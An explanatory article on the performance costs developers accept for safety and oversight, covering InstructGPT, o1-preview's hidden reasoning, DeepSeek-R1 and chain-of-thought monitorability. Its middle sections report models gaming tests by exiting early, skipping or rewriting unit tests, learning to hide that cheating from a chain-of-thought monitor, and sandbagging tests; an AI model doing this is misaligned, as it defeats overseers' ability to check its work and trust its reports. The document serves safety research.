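# When AI developers knowingly accept worse performance for safety or oversight

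## What counts as a knowing sacrifice and how to check one

AI developers sometimes release a system that is weaker, slower, more expensive or later than another they could have released, because the better-performing one would be more dangerous or harder for people to oversee. This choice counts as a sacrifice if the developer makes it knowingly. Companies have cited safety as their reason for holding back features, blocking some types of request, removing material from training data and delaying models. They gave up a lot in some of these cases, but in others they may have given up little, benefited commercially, or lacked the computing power to do otherwise. Their public statements can look much the same in each case.

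Researchers use the term "alignment tax", or in some papers "safety tax", for the performance lost, or the extra money or time spent, in making a system safe, compared with the same system without the safety measure. A company can incur this tax without noticing. Because a sacrifice is a decision, judging one takes evidence about what the developer knew and why it acted, as well as how much performance was lost.

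### How developers make a model, and where the evidence appears

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, from data collection to monitoring after release. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Some also use data filtering, which means removing selected material, such as passages containing dangerous knowledge, so that the model never learns it. In pretraining, which takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in this text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to do what a user wants.

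Further training supplies that tendency. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and the training software rewards those that score well. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. It can also come from human judgments of which answer is better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

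RL also produces reasoning models, which write text for their own use, called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models, this training teaches them to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. People or other programs can also read the chain of thought to oversee the model. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what is observable, especially its chain of thought.

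Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and may add safeguards. A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program or model that inspects requests, answers or internal activity and flags or blocks the risky ones. Many developers have also published a safety framework that sets out which safeguards each dangerous ability requires, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can give up performance at any of these stages, and a loss that begins in the training data leaves different evidence from one that begins in a classifier.

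Evidence of such trade-offs is scattered. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. It carries a date and often many numbers, but the company picks the tests, and the numbers usually describe the model it released, not a version it might have released instead. Technical papers are better evidence of how much performance a safety measure sacrifices, because researchers often train the same model with and without the measure. Interviews and staff members' posts sometimes reveal what people inside a company knew before a launch. Later recollections can be franker about motives than anything a company publishes at the time, but the person remembering knows how events turned out and may have a reputation to defend.

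### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, divided the alignment tax into three in an essay from around the start of 2023, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does on a task than the unaligned one. A development tax consists of researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

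Leike put rough figures on two of these. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, its underlying model, and noted that most of this expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time for the whole procedure had fallen from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because the team could reuse data and code. His example for performance was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. The competing Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and spread more widely, though Leike added that the products also differed in other ways.

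Kokotajlo's earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) also separated performance, cost and date, but it compared a system with its competitors. Leike compares performance with that of the developer's own unaligned model. The choice of baseline can change whether a system counts as performing worse. A company whose best model is far ahead of the market can give up a good deal of performance by Leike's measure and still sell the strongest product, without losing customers. A company with close competitors may lose customers over a drop of a few points.

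Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He was less worried about AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to compete with rival products. If such work would cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding material about well-behaved AI to training data, lists complexity of implementation alongside lost ability among the things that put developers off a safety technique. The safety methods in general use are therefore disproportionately those that are simple to implement and reduce ability little, so a company's use of many of them is weak evidence that it has given anything up.

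### InstructGPT and the cost of human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported an early and unusually full set of measurements for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labelers. They then had labelers rank alternative answers, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

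The labelers liked the result, but scores fell on several public benchmarks: SQuADv2 (answering questions about a passage, or recognising that it holds no answer), DROP (questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, often with numbers), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene) and French-to-English translation. The scores below are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. "Few-shot" prompts included worked examples and "zero-shot" prompts did not.

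| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
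| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows the effect of a repair. At each step of RL the team also trained the model a little on ordinary pretraining text, so that the quantity to be maximised became:

objective = reward − β × (drift from the supervised model) + γ × (log-likelihood of pretraining text)

The β term was already there to keep the model from straying too far in pursuit of reward. Raising β to a hundred times its usual value in a smaller model did not restore the lost scores, but the γ term recovered most of them. With worked examples in the prompt, the γ term cut the translation loss from 13.3 points to 3.2 and eliminated the SQuADv2 loss. On zero-shot DROP, however, it cut the loss only from 14.5 points to 12.3. Most of that loss had come from supervised fine-tuning, after which the model scored 15.8.

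Mixing in pretraining text doubled the time that RL took, though this training still used only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. OpenAI had in effect accepted a little more training to reduce the loss in performance. The model also gave fewer answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Under the standard prompt, the share was 69%, down from 75% after plain RLHF but still far above GPT-3's 25%.

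None of this makes InstructGPT a sacrifice. Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that classification and question answering, which are common in public benchmarks, made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. For most customers, the aligned model was the better product. It was not especially safe, either. The team put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and the finished model would follow harmful instructions in most cases.

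Later research on reasoning models has found steeper trade-offs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. That is too strong, given how much of the InstructGPT loss depended on the training recipe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more defensibly concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and leave open whether gains in one require losses in the other.

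### Four questions for a claimed sacrifice

InstructGPT had a measured cost and a developer who knew about it, and still fails as an example of restraint. Four questions help to sort such cases:

1. Was a better-performing option available?
2. Did the developer know the cost when it chose?
3. Did the developer give safety or oversight as a reason at the time?
4. Did the worse option actually ship, or did the restriction actually bind?

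An option counts as available if somebody could point to it, such as a stronger model inside the company, an earlier version without the safeguard, or a rival's product that does the thing in question. A design the company might have built with another year and more money is much weaker evidence. A company without enough chips to serve its largest model to the public isn't making a sacrifice by withholding it, even if it later cites caution. "Better-performing" also has to mean better at what users want, which rules out InstructGPT as an example.

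It is easiest to show that a developer knew about a performance loss when it ran the comparison itself and published it, as OpenAI did with the benchmark scores. An admission in a launch announcement is also enough. A loss that nobody anticipated is an accident at first, but it can become a knowing sacrifice if, for example, the developer discovers after launch that a safeguard blocks many harmless requests and keeps it anyway.

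The developer's statement of its reason has to date from the time of the decision, because motives are easy to supply afterwards. A statement from the time may be insincere, but it can't have been tailored to later events. Safety need not have been the only or main reason, though the other reasons affect what the case proves. Without such a statement, the decision may still have been a sacrifice, but an outsider has no good way to tell.

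Finally, a conditional promise involves no sacrifice until its condition is met. A company that promises to stop training if a model reaches some level of danger gives up nothing while its models stay below that level, or if it redefines the level when they reach it. For a delayed or cancelled model, the evidence to look for is a period when the company already had the model but customers went without it.

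### Measuring what the developer gave up

The most direct measure is the score lost at equal compute:

score lost = score without the safety measure − score with it

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus its score after safety training. That difference includes the effects of everything done after pretraining, including the work that makes a model useful at all. *SAVeR²* (2026) isolates the effect of safety training better by using the finished reasoning model, just before safety training, as its baseline. It counts the tax as zero if reasoning does not get worse.

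An average score can also hide which users lose performance. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) looks for differences between languages by comparing four openly available models with copies whose refusals the researchers had disabled. They did this by removing a single direction from the models' internal numbers. The technique is useful to outsiders, who rarely see a developer's model from before safety training. But an altered copy only approximates the model the developer would have built without that training.

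Leike preferred to express lost performance as the extra compute needed to win it back:

extra compute = (compute with the measure ÷ compute without it − 1) × 100%, at equal score

In Leike's first example, an aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer, so the tax is 100%. This percentage converts easily into money. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike arrived at 40% by counting all four runs. Counting only the three extra runs, as the first example does, gives 30%. Some losses can't be expressed as extra compute, because more compute will not restore a fact that data filtering removed or get an answer past a safeguard that blocks the subject.

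For safeguards that refuse or block, the natural measure is the false-refusal rate:

false-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

The rate means little without the same figure for the system without the safeguard, or at least for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning models, allows a comparison with a predecessor. On an internal set of harmless but tricky requests, the older GPT-4o failed to comply with 9% and the new o1-preview with 7%. On XSTest, a public set, the figures were 7.6% and 2.4%. The share of safe answers to difficult harmful prompts was also higher for o1-preview, at 93% compared with 71% for GPT-4o. On these tests o1-preview was both safer and less obstructive, although the two models differed in many other ways. Test sets of this kind consist of borderline cases, so their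 rates do not apply to everyday use. The rates also don't count answers that comply but hedge so much that they are useless, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed in InstructGPT.

Delay is the simplest to write down and the hardest to verify:

days of delay = actual release date − date on which the model would otherwise have shipped

Only the actual release date is public. The date the model would have been released without the safety work is an estimate, and a company that wants credit for patience has an interest in setting it early. Safety testing may also run alongside work on pricing, interfaces or data centres that would have held up the launch anyway. The delay due to safety is then shorter than the testing period, and may be zero. A day's delay also hurts the company more in a week when a competitor launches than in a quiet month.

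### A worked case: the hidden reasoning of o1-preview

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it showed users the model's answers and a model-generated summary of its reasoning, but not the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's announcement said that a hidden chain of thought offered an unusual chance to monitor a model, for instance for signs that it was manipulating the user. For that to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company would not train the chain of thought to follow policy or please users. (OpenAI later reported that strong supervision of the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.) Without that training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI did not want customers to see, so the company hid it.

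OpenAI plainly had a better option, in the sense of a more useful one, because the text already existed and only needed to be displayed. Rivals displayed theirs within months. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article on OpenAI's later model o3-mini, lists DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview as competitors that let users see their reasoning. Hiding the text didn't change the model, so it didn't lower test scores, used almost no extra compute, caused no refusals and need not have delayed the launch. The loss on all four measures was about zero. The decision instead hurt people who would have used the text to check an answer or find out where a prompt had gone wrong. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison objected to it as someone who builds on these systems. Developers were also paying for the hidden text, because OpenAI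 charged for reasoning tokens.

OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that the decision "has disadvantages", and said it had tried to make up for them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. A post by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, which appears in Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025), is more specific evidence that the company knew what it was giving up. Brown recalled that when OpenAI briefed people before the launch, watching the live chain of thought was usually what convinced them that the model was a big deal. OpenAI had therefore seen the appeal of what it withheld, though nobody appears to have measured it.

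In its announcement, OpenAI listed three considerations behind its decision to hide the chain of thought, without ranking them: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue monitoring. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on OpenAI's reasoning, which is known as distillation. In the forum thread *OpenAI o1*, one participant welcomed the news that OpenAI was not training the hidden text to obey its content policy, since the model would then have less incentive to conceal deceptive thoughts. Another could not reconcile this with OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the announcement that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach values. The two passages are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the rules and then did not reward or punish what it wrote in the chain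 of thought, but the announcement does not state this explicitly.

The restriction did limit what OpenAI showed, even under some pressure. In February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 with its reasoning visible, OpenAI began to show fuller summaries but still withheld the raw text. Its explanations that month were mostly about business and convenience. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* quotes a representative who said that the raw text was hard to understand, and the chief product officer, Kevin Weil, who wrote that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation".

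OpenAI did not rank its reasons for hiding o1-preview's chain of thought until September 2026, when its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that the company had deliberately designed the model this way to protect the chain of thought from "supervision pressure in the long term". The idea seems to be that once customers can read the text, their complaints will push the developer to clean it up through training, which would make it poor evidence of what the model is doing. In a footnote, Pachocki called preventing distillation "a secondary reason" and wrote that monitorability was the bigger priority throughout development.

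The timing of Pachocki's essay calls for some caution. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) records that OpenAI had come under criticism days earlier over reports that its new Astra model used recurrent depth, a design that passes internal results through the same layers several times before producing text. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, thought Pachocki had hurried to head off misunderstandings about monitorability. As chief scientist of a company facing that criticism, Pachocki had reason to stress how much it had always cared about monitorability. But he also conceded in his essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing, which he would not have volunteered if he were only defending the company.

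OpenAI had a commercial motive and admitted it from the start. That does not show that the safety motive was invented, because OpenAI mentioned monitoring in its 2024 announcement, two years before anyone needed it as a defence. But because the motives were mixed, this case can't be used to estimate how much OpenAI would give up for oversight. Hiding the text preserved the option of monitoring and also protected the company's lead over its rivals, which may have been worth more than the goodwill of the developers it annoyed. Either motive alone might have been enough for OpenAI to hide the text.

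Choices are better evidence when the two motives would lead to different decisions. Fear of imitation gives a company a reason to hide its model's reasoning from outsiders, but no reason to avoid training that reasoning once it is hidden. A concern for monitoring does explain that restraint. It explains the hiding less well, since a company could in principle publish the raw text, put up with the complaints and still decline to train on it, which would let independent researchers look for misbehaviour too. The 2024 decision preserved OpenAI's own oversight but made oversight by everyone else somewhat harder. Pachocki wrote that monitorability had "explicitly" been the bigger priority, which suggests that people at OpenAI said or wrote as much during development. A dated document from that time would be stronger evidence than his recollection.

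## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Every developer of a reasoning model has to decide what training should reward, and OpenAI's decision not to train o1-preview's hidden reasoning was one such choice. In RL, the model writes a chain of thought and then an answer, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, scores the attempt. Training makes the whole text of a high-scoring attempt more likely, including the reasoning, so it shapes the chain of thought even when the grader is given only the answer.

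The simplest policy is to score only the result. The model can then use whatever reasoning works, which is usually best for performance, and it gains nothing by disguising a bad plan, but nothing keeps the text readable. The developer can instead have the grader penalise reasoning that looks bad, such as a stated plan to cheat. This may improve the model's behaviour, but the model can also avoid the penalty by changing only what it writes. A more limited step is to reward a readable form, such as reasoning in a single language, without judging the content. This may lower performance a little. It helps an overseer follow the text but does not guarantee that the text contains what the overseer needs to know.

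### The price of a single language

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, first tried rewarding little besides correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. Software checked accuracy against a reference answer or test cases. The format reward only required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

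For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

An attempt at an English question with 900 English words out of 1,000 would get a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct answer to a mathematics problem was worth 1, so writing half the words in the wrong language lost an attempt half as much as getting the answer wrong. The language reward mattered even more on questions where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. The software generated 16 attempts at each question and scored each one by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If all 16 were equally accurate and kept to the format, only the language reward determined which ones training reinforced.

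DeepSeek tested how the language reward affected performance with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, with and without the reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores were lower. DeepSeek described this loss as slight and published it as a pair of training curves, without giving a number. The experiment doesn't show how much performance the full-sized model lost.

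R1's scores fell much further at another point in its development. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported scores for each stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, partly to make its thinking easier to read. The language reward came in the next stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

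| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the example reasoning | After RL with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Guo and colleagues attributed the early drop in reasoning scores to the small number of examples. The language reward cannot have caused the drop, because DeepSeek had not yet introduced that reward. After DeepSeek introduced it, three of the four scores recovered much of their loss. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Each stage changed several things at once, so these gaps don't measure how much performance was lost by making the reasoning readable, but the loss could be larger than the ablation suggests.

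DeepSeek knew of a loss and released the readable model anyway, so the case passes three of the four tests for a sacrifice, but it fails the test about motive. DeepSeek justified the language reward by saying it "aligns with human preferences, making it more readable". R1's users could see its reasoning, so readable reasoning was part of the product. DeepSeek also trained on the content of the reasoning. Its helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its safety reward covered both. The model could therefore lose reward for harmful text in its reasoning even if its answer was harmless.

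Later studies conflict on whether mixing languages helps a model. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that forcing models to keep to one language lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy. Both teams restricted what a finished model could write, whereas DeepSeek changed the training, so neither result measures how much DeepSeek's method reduced performance.

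OpenAI had faced a similar trade-off in 2024 with the solutions that models show to people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to check. To counter this, they trained models against each other. A small "verifier" learned to judge solutions, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. People working under time pressure could check the resulting solutions more reliably, but the model was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone.

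### Training against a monitor

The main evidence on penalising bad reasoning also comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports two experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a high reward without doing the task properly.

The first took place during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model earned its reward on coding tasks when its code passed unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. It found two tricks that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip them. The team used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as a monitor. GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and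 outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. The reasoning was often blunt, and one example included the words "Let's hack". With access to the chain of thought, 23% of GPT-4o's flags matched neither trick, compared with 19% without it, though some of those may have been other kinds of cheating.

A monitor this good could also serve as a grader, and the team tried this in the second experiment, on a less advanced model. They deliberately made cheating easy by leaving the unit tests editable, though they told the model not to edit them. To detect cheating without reading the reasoning, they undid the model's changes to the tests and counted a solution as a cheat if it had passed all the tests before but now failed. A model trained only to pass the tests soon learned to cheat. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every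 case.

The team then trained a second copy that earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and by the end of training the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the chain of thought discussed reasonable ways to fix the code, and the model then rewrote a test so that it would pass. Baker and colleagues called this obfuscated reward hacking.

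That comparison was not quite fair to the first model, because a developer could also use the monitor after training to reject suspicious answers. The team simulated this by letting each model try up to 32 times to produce an answer the monitor accepted. Early in training, the copy trained against the monitor still did better, with more genuine solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of undetected cheating began to rise quickly, while the first model's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the first model, trained without the monitor, often failed to produce an acceptable answer in 32 tries. Its openness about cheating made it easy to oversee, but a developer who relied on the monitor would have got fewer answers from it.

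In this experiment, a developer could have kept the gain by stopping training before the model learned to hide its cheating. The team could identify that point because they had an independent test for cheating. Real training usually has no such test, so when a monitor stops flagging cheating, developers can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended giving up the early gain and keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought.

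The evidence has limits, some of which the researchers pointed out. The hidden cheats were simple, and the monitor missed them partly because it couldn't see the model's actions. A model may find it hard to carry out a more complex hack without writing down the plan. The experiment shows that a model can learn to conceal cheating, but not how much pressure would cause this in the training of a leading model. The recommended policy also left some pressure in place. The team used the monitor's flags to find and repair weak tasks in OpenAI's main training, and those repairs could slowly favour hacks the monitor failed to notice.

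The experiment showed that the restraint OpenAI had announced with o1-preview could mean giving up better performance, at least early in training. The company still had the policy in April 2026, when Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought. That wording leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. By the four questions, the policy is a real sacrifice, but its size is unknown because OpenAI has measured the lost performance only on a less advanced model.

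### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues proposed the name "monitorability tax" for the disadvantages a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning useful to overseers, such as slightly worse performance or higher computing costs. Developers can easily meet some goals without putting pressure on the chain of thought. A company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have a separate model summarise it, as OpenAI did with o1-preview, and leave the original alone. Saving money is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because shorter chains of thought cost less to generate but give a monitor less to read. Penalising length may also teach a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

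In December 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the tax in a paper called "Monitoring Monitorability". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the work, describes 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that this changed the model's behaviour.
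- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict something about the result that the researchers can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task.

The basic score multiplies two rates:

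g-mean² = share of positive cases the monitor catches × share of negative cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating solutions and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest solutions.

In almost every setting, monitoring worked much better when it included the chain of thought than when it covered only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two large RL runs did not materially reduce monitorability, which gives some support to the policy of rewarding results without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might have a different effect.

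The researchers also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold. They gave them all RL on the same tasks and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before answering. A larger model does more computation for every token (a word or word fragment), so it has more opportunity to work things out without writing them down. The team measured ability by the average pass rate on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and Codeforces, a set of programming problems. They found that a smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it needed more compute to answer.

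An example with invented figures shows how to calculate the tax. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so:

operations per answer = 2 × parameters × tokens written

| Option | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Operations per answer | Questions right | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 100 billion | 1,000 | 200 trillion | 70% | 0.50 |
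| Small model, high effort | 20 billion | 8,000 | 320 trillion | 70% | 0.80 |
| Large model, more effort | 100 billion | 1,600 | 320 trillion | 72% | 0.55 |

The small model matches the first option's ability but uses 60% more compute, and it uses the same compute as the third option but scores two points lower on accuracy. OpenAI calls both losses a "monitorability tax". Both figures can describe the same decision, so a developer that quotes one should say which it means. The small model may also take longer to answer, since it has to write eight times as many tokens as in the first option, but OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

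OpenAI described the loss of ability in its results as small and the gain in monitorability as large. But it trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well. It also tested ability on the same kinds of task it had used in training, so the smaller models might lose more on unfamiliar work. More importantly, OpenAI wrote only that it "may become necessary" to accept such a loss, and did not commit to doing so.

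A developer could also use less computation by questioning the model after it has answered. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had done "something sketchy" and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This improved monitoring, especially at low reasoning effort, and a developer would need to generate the extra text only when it had reason to look more closely. The models revealed less in their direct answers than in the new chains of thought, so the method still depends on leaving the chain of thought alone.

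Measurement errors could lead a developer to accept worse performance unnecessarily. The 2025 paper reported an apparent fall in monitorability late in one RL run, on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Guan and colleagues later traced this to chance. The test compared 30 runs with an inducement to sandbag and 30 without, and counted a case whenever the runs with the inducement did worse. If the inducement had no effect, about half of the cases would still show a difference in the expected direction, and the monitor would be scored as missing sandbagging that had not happened. The corrected method uses some of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and the rest to score the monitor. With that change, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to report a result.

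Guan and colleagues also promised that OpenAI would publish monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI added results to the cards of several existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released most of the test sets, which lets outsiders compare one model with the next. The tests could still overstate how monitorable a model is if it can tell when it is being observed. In separate research, OpenAI has examined whether models can deliberately change their reasoning to evade a monitor.

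### When graders see the reasoning by accident

A developer that has a policy of leaving a model's reasoning alone can still train against it through a software error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum that draws on Anthropic's own disclosures, describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had gone unnoticed in the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It affected tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.

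This was not the first such incident at Anthropic. A separate error had exposed the reasoning to graders in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. In the later incidents, Anthropic had meant to forgo grading the reasoning but failed to do so.

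Exposing a model's reasoning to graders does not necessarily change the model. One commenter on the post argued that the grader for an office task checks only whether the model completed the task, so the reasoning should not have affected the score. Another replied that graders often apply general rules of conduct and would mark down an attempt that announced a plan to cheat. Who is right depends on the instructions Anthropic's graders had. If the second commenter is right, the affected episodes resembled OpenAI's second experiment, but with a weaker and less consistent penalty.

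The larger error should have been easy to find. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests that somebody could have read 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes have a fault, the chance of missing it in 100 independent samples is:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,000

The same check would catch a fault affecting 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time. An automated test could do better by altering the chain of thought, leaving everything else in the attempt unchanged, and checking whether the score changes. The post estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, which is trivial next to the cost of training the model. It suggests that Anthropic had not done this because the company's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

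OpenAI, which relies much more on readable reasoning, made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect when graders could see a model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found several affected models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of trying not to grade chains of thought.

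Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and added information in response to its criticisms. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that accidentally had access to the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts. This access had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during that part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

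The remaining concern was about rare statements. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down each time, the penalty would have reached 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which is a multiplication error.) Average scores would hardly have changed, but over a very large training run the model might have learned to stop mentioning the wish. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is without knowing how much RL the model received, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed signs of bad goals.

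Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it informative, even if the software works perfectly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training on the answer alone can make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so that training reinforces both. Redwood Research thought this spillover could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident. It also noted that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out.

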